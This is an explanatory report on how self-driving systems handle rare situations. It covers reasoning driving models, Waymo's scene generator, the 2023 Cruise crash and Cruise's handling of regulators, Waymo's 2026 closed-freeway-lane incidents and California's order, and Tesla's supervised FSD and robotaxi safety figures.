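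### Driving models that reason in words

Another approach is meant to make the car less dependent on having seen each situation. A language model may have learned from text that children cross in front of school buses, even if few of its driving examples show it. Some driving models therefore describe the scene and reason about it in words before they plan a path.

WOD-E2E lets us compare such models with others. The table includes the entries that Xu and colleagues describe and results from three other papers. The model in *NoRD* (2026) uses a language model but skips the reasoning. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) states its intended action in words that developers can check against its path. The last row comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path.

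| Model | Puts its reasoning or intended action into words | Overall score | Score on "Spotlight" scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 | – |
| NoRD | No | 7.71 | 6.53 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 | 6.65 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 | – |
| RAP | No | 8.04 | 7.20 |
| DriveMA (smaller version) | Yes | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| Best published result, October 2026 | Yes | 8.14 | – |

The top two models reason in words, but RAP, which does not, scores only 0.1 points below the leader. AutoVLA reasons in words and has the lowest score in the table. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between AutoVLA and Poutine to the training reward. Poutine's training rewarded high rater scores, which the test measures, while AutoVLA's rewarded staying close to the recorded path. The models also differ in training data and design, so the results do not isolate the effect of reasoning in words. Where the table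 gives scores for "Spotlight" scenes, which contain unusual objects, they are about a point below the overall scores, whether or not the model reasons in words.

The test would also miss some of the school-bus failures. It scores one plan, made at the earliest moment when the hazard is visible, without having the model drive. A model that planned to stop for a bus could get full marks even if it would have set off again ten seconds later with the stop arm still out. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic simulation of all the sensors would have taken too much computing power.

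### Generating scenes that the fleet never met

Simulation can test what a car does after its first decision. The Waymo World Model, built by Waymo, generates artificial driving scenes as camera images and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

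Engineers can control the scenes in three ways. They can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also replay a real drive but have the car act differently, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. The system can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

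In simulation, engineers could vary a school bus's lights, the weather and the children's movements thousands of times without endangering anyone. They could also keep each simulation running until the bus pulled away, to catch cases where the car stopped but set off again too early. But the simulated bus and traffic would have to behave realistically as well as look realistic, because the car may be misjudging what a bus driver is about to do.

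In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a survey of such generators, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that long simulations can drift from reality or include things that make no sense. They add that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving. Waymo's examples include a flooded street, but its cars drove into real floods in April and May 2026.

Even with perfectly realistic scenes, simulation can only estimate how often the car fails in the situations that engineers generate. It can't show how often those situations occur in real traffic, or which others the car will meet. Suppose engineers generate 1,000 kinds of rare scene and train the car until it handles all of them. The simulated results will be the same whether those kinds account for 90 per cent of the surprises on real roads or 5 per cent, but real failures may fall by about 90 per cent in the first case and only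 about 5 per cent in the second.

The Good-Turing method can't use generated scenes to fill this gap, because it needs observations from the road. A developer could instead record each new surprise the fleet encounters and check whether the generator had already produced something similar. The share of surprises with a match would estimate how well the generated scenes cover real ones. Waymo's announcement doesn't include this figure or any measurement of how much simulated driving has reduced failures on the road.

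## Two orders from California: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's freeways in 2026

If a developer can't fix a failure quickly, it can stop driving where the failure occurs, and a regulator can order it to. In October 2023, California's DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, ordered General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise to stop all driverless operation in the state. General Motors later gave up robotaxis. The DMV's order to Waymo in November 2026 covered only freeways.

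### The Cruise crash

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash of 2 October 2023 from the Cruise car's data. Its technical report accompanied an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published in January 2024. At about 9.30 p.m. on the day of the crash, the driverless Cruise and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco.

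1. The light turned green and both cars moved off. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise's lane and stopped in the Nissan's.
2. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise's path. Its driver did not stay at the scene.
3. The Cruise steered slightly to the right and braked, but it was still travelling at nearly 19 miles per hour when it hit her. She ended up underneath it.
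4. The software detected a collision but misread it as an impact on the car's side. The car stopped.
5. After a side impact, the software's response was to clear the lane. The car set off again to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.
6. The car stopped for good when it detected a problem with one of its wheels. It had not recognised that someone was underneath, although a side camera had her lower legs in view throughout.

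Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But the choice between pulling over and staying put depended on the software detecting what the car had hit and where that person was, so the fallback had an edge case of its own. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

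*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also faults the car's behaviour before the impact. A careful driver who sees a pedestrian stranded in front of a car in the next lane has reason to slow down, even if their own lane is clear.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so they would stay still after a similar collision. It told NHTSA that without the change, such a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet that drove 100 million miles in a year would have one to ten such collisions.

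### What Cruise told regulators

When Cruise staff met DMV officials the day after the crash, they knew that the car had dragged the woman but did not mention it. According to Quinn Emanuel, they meant to rely on the full video to show this, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

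On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its grounds included the cars' performance, which it judged unsafe for the public, and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a human driver. Two days later, the company stopped driverless operation across the country.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior people in December. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

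General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. By then Cruise had resumed testing with human drivers but had not restarted its driverless service.

The crash would have given the DMV a reason to act even if Cruise had been completely open, since the car had seriously injured someone and might have done the same to someone else. Cruise had a software remedy within about five weeks, but it could not restore officials' trust in its account of its own cars as quickly, and they needed that trust to judge whether the remedy worked. The concealment probably explains much of the shutdown's severity and length. It is harder to say how much it contributed to General Motors' decision, because the robotaxi business was also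 losing a great deal of money.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to passengers in November 2025. Its cars began entering closed lanes the following spring, according to two filings that Waymo made with NHTSA in June and July 2026 and press accounts of a third in November:

| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | Safety committee began its review on 20 April |
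| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Tried to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway service nationwide after the state's order, then recalled 4,488 cars |

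In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing the ramps and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones separating an open lane from a closed one. Waymo said the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still drive between them.

Elliot Slade, one of the May passengers, told CBS News that there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

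In the July filing, Waymo told NHTSA that its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. It started installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operation on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to July, starting in Phoenix on the 29th. The June date may refer to the first cars back on the freeway, and the July date to the return of passenger service.

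The first of the eight incidents that Waymo later listed happened on 1 October. On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", a phrase from its November filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that the aim was to keep cars away from closures rather than improve how they handled them. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

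Counting incidents can exaggerate the number of separate mistakes. Twelve of the 13 spring cases happened on two days, probably because cars with the same software encountered the same closures and made the same mistake. Three cases on one day therefore show that the change of 6 November was not enough, but they don't prove that it had no effect.

### The state's order

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both deployment and driverless testing. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people and equipment were working. It noted that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May.

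The order cites three cars that entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to 5 November, which would put them among the eight earlier cases. But the DMV described Burlingame as the latest in the series, even though Waymo's filing lists three cars on 9 November. Either the DMV had not yet counted the 9 November cars when it wrote the order, or the two documents give different dates for one event.

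The other incident in the order happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break so that someone could clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, and other drivers stay behind them. The Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until officers blocked it with their cars. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down anyway, because a police car swerving in front of him was a clear enough signal.

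Waymo went further than the order required and stopped driverless freeway service in every state. It filed the recall on 19 November, covering its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. At the start of December, its driverless cars were still restricted to other roads, and it tested on freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel.

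The California order has no end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, and the DMV will then decide whether to let them back. The DMV could issue this more limited kind of order because of rules it adopted in April 2026, which let it restrict part of a driverless service for public safety, as Freedom Bunker explains.

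The companies' honesty is therefore only one possible reason the two orders differed. Waymo kept its city service under newer rules, and its closed-lane incidents had injured nobody, whereas a Cruise car had dragged a woman along a street. The DMV also has not publicly accused Waymo of misleading it, so the agency can restrict the activity that failed while still relying on the company's reports about the rest.

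### Why a map can't exclude closures

A map records the fixed layout of a freeway, but a lane can close within minutes when a crew puts out cones or a crash blocks the road. A list of planned roadworks helps, but work can start early, finish late or move along the road. A traffic break is even harder to handle, because the closed stretch moves with the police cars.

To avoid closures while still using freeways, Waymo needs one of two things to work each time. Its information has to be complete and current enough to send the car another way, or the car has to recognise the closure when it gets there. An invented example shows how quickly small gaps add up. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 freeway trips a day, and one planned route in 100 runs into a closed lane. The company's information catches 95 per cent of these and the car handles 95 per cent of the rest correctly. The number of cars entering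 closed lanes is then

10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.25 a day

or one every four days. Waymo's real rate between 1 October and 9 November was 11 in 40 days, about the same, although its actual trip numbers and detection rates may be quite different from these.

Koopman had warned about such limits in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He counted construction zones as the third problem, after floods and school buses, for which Waymo made a quick fix, kept driving and then had more incidents. He concluded that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice" because nobody can track every hazard in real time. The autumn incidents support his conclusion, as do the floods that caught Waymo's cars in Atlanta after the company had tightened its weather limits.

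Koopman also points out that all three recalls came after prominent news stories, although he accepts that this does not prove the stories caused them. The June filing gives a more mixed picture, since Waymo's committee met within a day of the incidents of 19 April and 18 May but took nine days to review the first one in Phoenix.

### Withdrawing from a whole type of road

The route planner can enforce a freeway ban before a trip starts, because it only needs data on which roads are freeways, not on where traffic cones are that night.

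The limit can still fail, as it did when a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 in October 2025. But it is much easier for a company to check a planned route against a fixed list of roads, and to test that check, than to verify that a car will recognise every arrangement of cones.

City streets have closures too, so the ban mainly removes the high speeds. A car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 and needs much more room to stop. On a city street, a car that can't handle a closure can usually slow down or stop with less risk from traffic behind it, though it may still block the road.

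A fixed boundary can also leave a car with no permitted route. In April 2024, when Waymo's cars could use Bay Area freeways only with a human driver, one returning to the depot came to a closure near a ramp to US 101. It pulled over into a coned-off area, and other vehicles followed. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that the car could not reroute because the only other way out was the freeway. Six Waymos got stuck, and staff took about 30 minutes to clear them. A company that excludes a road type therefore has to keep its cars away from places where such a road is the only exit.

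The effect on passengers depends on the city. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its service on other roads continues at more than half a million trips a week. But Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that in a state like California, losing freeways could change routes, lengthen trips and affect how the price compares with Uber or Lyft.

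The freeway suspension affects airport trips most. In comments to the *New York Times* reported in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman said that these trips were a huge part of the value Waymo could gain and that reaching San Francisco's airport on surface streets was possible but "not a lot of fun". If a trip takes 45 minutes on city streets instead of 20 on the freeway, a car can make fewer than half as many in a day.

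The ban may also reduce safety. Freeways have no crosswalks or junctions, and they generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Some trips that move to city streets will pass more pedestrians and cyclists, although at lower speeds. The ban's overall effect on injuries depends on how dangerous Waymo's freeway driving was. Waymo's published crash comparison can't be used to determine this because its figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

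The exclusion also makes it harder to gather the evidence needed to end it. Suppose Waymo wanted to show with 95 per cent confidence that it had cut the autumn rate of incidents by nine-tenths, to about one every 36 days. By the rule of three, it would need about 110 days of freeway driving at the autumn volume without entering a closed lane. Test cars with specialists on board probably drive far fewer miles than the full service did, so gathering this evidence from ordinary driving alone would take much longer. Staged closures on a test track would speed this up, but only for layouts the testers think of.

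### Waymo's reply

Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused a collision or an injury, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company also points to its low overall rate of injury crashes.

None of the 11 incidents led to a collision. Waymo's cars are good at avoiding objects they detect, which may protect workers even when a car is in the wrong lane. But 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is small. If 24 per cent of such entries led to a collision, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. The real risk is probably much lower than 24 per cent, but these incidents can't establish that, especially as several of the cars may have entered the same closure on the same night.

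It is harder to accept that the incidents were isolated, because Waymo reported 24 entries into closed lanes in seven months, and the entries continued after a recall meant to prevent them. Workers behind cones depend on drivers staying out and may have their backs to traffic. The DMV did not have to wait for a car to hit a worker before deciding the risk was too high.

### An instruction the car could no longer see

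The second recall of 19 November also covered all 4,488 cars, but it concerned ordinary junctions, where a freeway ban doesn't help. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises Waymo's account of the crash that led to it. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. A Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

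The car had recognized the signal, so training it on more pictures of officers with raised hands might not have prevented the crash. It also needed to keep following the instruction after the officer disappeared from view, as human drivers easily do. Software that decides mostly from what its sensors currently detect may stop following the instruction once it no longer detects the officer.

A car that follows a simple rule, such as staying stopped until the officer waves it on, could block the junction indefinitely if the officer leaves without giving another signal. To avoid this, it has to work out whether the officer is hidden or gone, or ask a remote assistant, who may not be able to see the officer either.

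Narrowing the operating domain would not help much here. Waymo can route cars around a football match where it knows police will direct traffic, but officers can take over any junction after a crash or a power failure, so excluding every such junction would mean excluding the whole city. Waymo therefore had to change the software. It started sending out updates in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

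## Tesla: a car meant to drive anywhere

Tesla set out to build a car that could drive itself on any road, whereas Waymo opens its service one area at a time. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with radar, lidar and detailed maps. Tesla's project is the closest example in driving to an unrestricted system. According to Tesla's product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the software "can drive your Tesla vehicle almost anywhere", but only if a person supervises it. Tesla has been slower than it promised to remove the need for supervision.

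Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company's robotaxis would reach "half of the US population" by the end of 2025 (Jacobs, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). When that date passed, the fleet was running only in Austin, Texas, with a Tesla employee in every car. Tesla then planned to enter seven more areas by the middle of 2026, and had reached five of them by late July. In October it promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

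### With an owner and without one

Most people who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software use the supervised version, which steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on highways and city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, classes it as driver assistance, which means that the driver remains responsible at all times and has to watch the road and take over when the software fails. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* puts active FSD subscriptions at 1.75 million in the third quarter of 2026.

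Tesla's driverless taxis run a modified version of FSD under much tighter limits. Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025 and began removing its safety monitors on 22 January 2026. By September the taxis ran without monitors in six cities in Texas and Florida, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. Live in the Future quotes a Reuters report that the service areas in several of the newer cities cover "less-trafficked neighborhoods outside the city centers". Some of the taxis are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. They began commercial service in Austin on 3 September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

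The supervised version has driven far more miles than the driverless taxis. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, Tesla's latest safety report lists 9.48 billion miles for the supervised version in North America over 12 months, with 1,579 "major collisions", in which an airbag or similar device deployed. The driverless taxis had covered 3.1 million miles by 18 October, about two-thirds of them in Austin. Over that distance, Tesla reported no airbag deployments, no pedestrians or cyclists hit and no injuries, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*.

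Using federal crash reports, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes in July 2026 involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. The count covers the older Autopilot system as well as FSD, and a report does not mean that the software caused the crash. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, the taxis account for 43 reports since July 2025. None of these crashes happened on a highway, and the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph. In one, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a car park, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb.

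The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crash reports in nearly two million driverless miles to the end of September, or about one per 80,000 miles. The supervised version has a major collision every six million miles. But the taxi reports include scrapes at walking pace, while the supervised figure covers only severe crashes, includes a lot of highway driving and is lower because drivers caught some of the car's mistakes. Airbag crashes are the closest to a common measure. At the supervised rate, about 0.5 airbag crashes would be expected in 3.1 million miles, so a record of zero does not show which version is safer.

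Tesla reports no injuries, but it counts an injury only if the taxi made the first contact, so it leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance. If the taxis crashed at the human rate, the chance of having no airbag crashes would be e^(−4.1), or about 1.7 per cent. That is fairly good evidence that they have fewer severe crashes, provided the estimate suits the quiet streets where they drive. The record on pedestrians and cyclists is too short to be informative, since average drivers would have hit none about 60 per cent of the time.

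Reported crashes of Tesla's driverless taxis rose more slowly than their mileage. There were three a month between May and July, nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead argues from this increase that the taxis are getting worse. But Tesla announced 380,000 driverless miles in late July, so there was roughly one report per 50,000 miles before August, compared with one per 100,000 in the two months after.

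### The driver as fallback

The supervised version can go almost anywhere because a person is supposed to handle whatever it can't. This arrangement may work less well as the software improves. A driver who has to take over only once a year gets much less practice than one who takes over every few miles, and months without a problem may convince them that watching is unnecessary.

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver fails to catch one in 1,000 of them. The car will crash every 100,000 miles on average. A better version makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but its driver gets bored and fails to catch one in 50. The car will now crash every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

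Experiments support the idea that people stop checking automation that seems dependable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers did a simulated flying task while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system switched between good and poor reliability caught about four-fifths.

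In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 drivers on a test track supervise a car that drove itself without trouble for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but these drivers seem to have expected the car to react.

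The time available is short even for a driver who is ready. At 65 mph, a car covers about 95 feet per second. If it brakes comfortably for a stationary obstacle, at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, it has to start about 470 feet away. Until that point, a car that has failed to notice the obstacle behaves exactly like one that has noticed it. Hard braking, at 0.7 times gravity, takes about 200 feet. The driver therefore has

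(470 − 200) ÷ 95 ≈ 2.8 seconds

to realise that the car is not slowing, decide to act and press the brake. An alert driver can do that. One who takes four seconds will hit the obstacle at nearly 50 mph. If fog hides the obstacle until it is 250 feet away, even an alert driver has only half a second.

Tesla replies that its drivers do pay attention. It reports in its submission that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds after an attention warning. This shows that most drivers were not visibly distracted, but neither were the ones who crashed on the test track. The monitoring can also fail. Digital Trends notes that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera can't monitor drivers in poor light or behind sunglasses. It also describes a driver in large sunglasses who was filmed apparently asleep on a Canadian highway in July 2026. If the system does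 detect prolonged inattention, it alerts the driver to take over and then stops the car.

Musk has sometimes weakened the message that drivers must watch the road. When he was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

### Glare, fog and dust

A driver is a better fallback if the car gives a warning when its cameras are impaired. NHTSA began investigating whether FSD does this in October 2024, and in March 2026 it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that conditions such as glare or dust had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's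 records showed more crashes like these, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla stopped relying on radar in 2021 and added software to detect poor visibility. It began working on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it announced a method called direct photon counting, which it said eliminated the glare problem. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

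NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is poor evidence that Tesla regretted dropping radar. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* reports that NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

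Glare and fog are common, and a fleet as large as Tesla's must have recorded a lot of both. More examples can't help the software detect a vehicle that the camera never captured, but they can teach it to recognise that its view is poor, which would let it slow down or warn the driver in time.

### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where highway patrol officers had closed four lanes with flares and cones while investigating a fatal crash. The Tesla hit a parked patrol car at freeway speed and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that FSD was on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

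Investigators have confirmed the closure, the impact and the injuries, but not that FSD was on. The evidence for that is mainly the driver's word, as Digital Trends points out, though the car's data logs could show whether it was. In June, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. Its driver also said he had been using the system, but the car's data showed that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

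If the Fairfield driver's account is right, the software failed to respond to the closure, and the monitoring failed to stop the car while its driver was asleep. Waymo's cars have also entered closed freeway lanes. Tesla's problems at emergency scenes go back to at least 2021, when NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes at such scenes involving Autopilot. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers. FSD is a different product from Autopilot, but it also relies on the driver to take over when the software fails.

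### What a large fleet can learn

Tesla tries to solve edge cases by collecting more of them than anyone else. Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about ten billion miles of data because some situations are extremely rare, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). The day after San Francisco's power cut stalled Waymo's taxis, Tesla's AI team posted that FSD had trained on billions of miles, "including power outages".

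By October 2026, Tesla owners had driven 16.7 billion miles with FSD, about 60 times Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. If a kind of situation occurs once per billion miles, Tesla's fleet has probably encountered it about 17 times, while Waymo's has about a one-in-four chance of having encountered it at all. For situations that occur once per 100 billion miles, Tesla's advantage is just as large but less useful, because its fleet would have encountered only about 15 per cent of them.

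Tesla's software can learn from a rare situation only if Tesla notices the event among billions of ordinary miles, retrieves the recording and works out what the car should have done. A driver's sudden takeover is a helpful signal, but a car that gets through a dangerous scene by luck may leave no sign. Even crashes have been hard to find. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and officials think it may have under-reported them as a result.

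Tesla's fleet has now driven well over Musk's ten billion miles, and customers still have to supervise their cars. Ten billion was a rough guess, so passing it proves little about the strategy, but it suggests that distance alone is a poor measure of whether the cars are ready to drive unsupervised.

### What Tesla's safety figures measure

Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. Its October figures, as Tesla Mag reports them, are:

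| How the car was driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6.01 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them (older cars) | 0.85 million |
| US average, estimated by Tesla | 0.66 million |

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman criticised an earlier edition of the report that used the same approach. Much of the ninefold gap is unrelated to FSD, because the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have. Comparing FSD with hand-driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking is fairer and reduces the gap to threefold.

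Drivers also use FSD more on highways, which have fewer severe crashes per mile. Tesla's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In 2025, highways made up 63 per cent of miles with FSD on the latest hardware, but 46 per cent of hand-driven miles. If other roads are three times as dangerous, as Tesla's baseline implied that year, the relative risks from the choice of road alone are

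FSD: 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.74

by hand: 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.08

FSD would therefore look 16 per cent safer even if it made no difference, but that explains only a small part of the threefold gap. Tesla also found 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD when it compared driving on the same type of road.

Differences in conditions on the same type of road are harder to adjust for. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or difficult scenes such as construction zones, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when driving is easier. Many edge cases occur in difficult conditions. If a driver switches FSD off in fog and later crashes, the crash counts against human driving.

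Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control six seconds before impact, too late to recover, Tesla would therefore count the crash as manual driving. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and that Tesla publishes no separate figures for deaths. He concludes that the report is not useful for judging FSD's safety.

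That goes a little too far. At the rate for manual driving, there would have been about 4,670 major collisions over 9.48 billion miles instead of 1,579. Missing reports are unlikely to explain the whole difference of about 3,100. Easier driving conditions might explain a good part of it, but outsiders can't check because Tesla withholds much of the relevant data. The figures are reasonable evidence that supervised FSD is not causing a large rise in severe crashes, but weak evidence for a threefold improvement.

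These figures do not give the crash rate of the software alone, because drivers corrected some of its mistakes before they led to crashes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Of these, 14 led to crashes or fires. The other 44 do not appear in collision statistics, but some might have been crashes if nobody had been at the wheel.

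### Why the taxis have limits

When Tesla removed the supervising driver, it restricted where, when and on what kinds of road the car could drive. Tesla may have begun with a few cities because any new taxi business needs vehicles, depots and permits, but that doesn't explain why it keeps the taxis off highways. Tesla has plenty of highway data, since supervised drivers do more than half of their FSD miles there. A more likely reason is that a mistake at 65 mph does far more harm than one at 20 mph, and a taxi has no driver to correct it.

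The taxis also depend on remote operators. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator was driving the car, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its rival Zoox describes remote driving. A remote driver can free a car when advice alone would not, but has to steer with a limited view of the surroundings.

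Tesla's taxis still face some difficult situations within these limits. According to AutoSpies, NHTSA confirmed in October that it was reviewing allegations that the taxis speed in school zones, which are common in the quiet neighbourhoods where the taxis operate.

Tesla's caution suggests that it did not yet trust the software alone on every road, though it may in the future. The company has already loosened some limits by removing most of its monitors and expanding from one city to six. Unsupervised driving in customers' cars would be a harder test, because owners live everywhere and expect to use highways. Tesla would have to decide what the car should do if it enters thick fog at 65 mph. The car could hand control to an owner who may be asleep, or find a safe place to stop. Tesla could also prevent the car from starting a trip when fog is likely, which would give it an operating domain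 like Waymo's.
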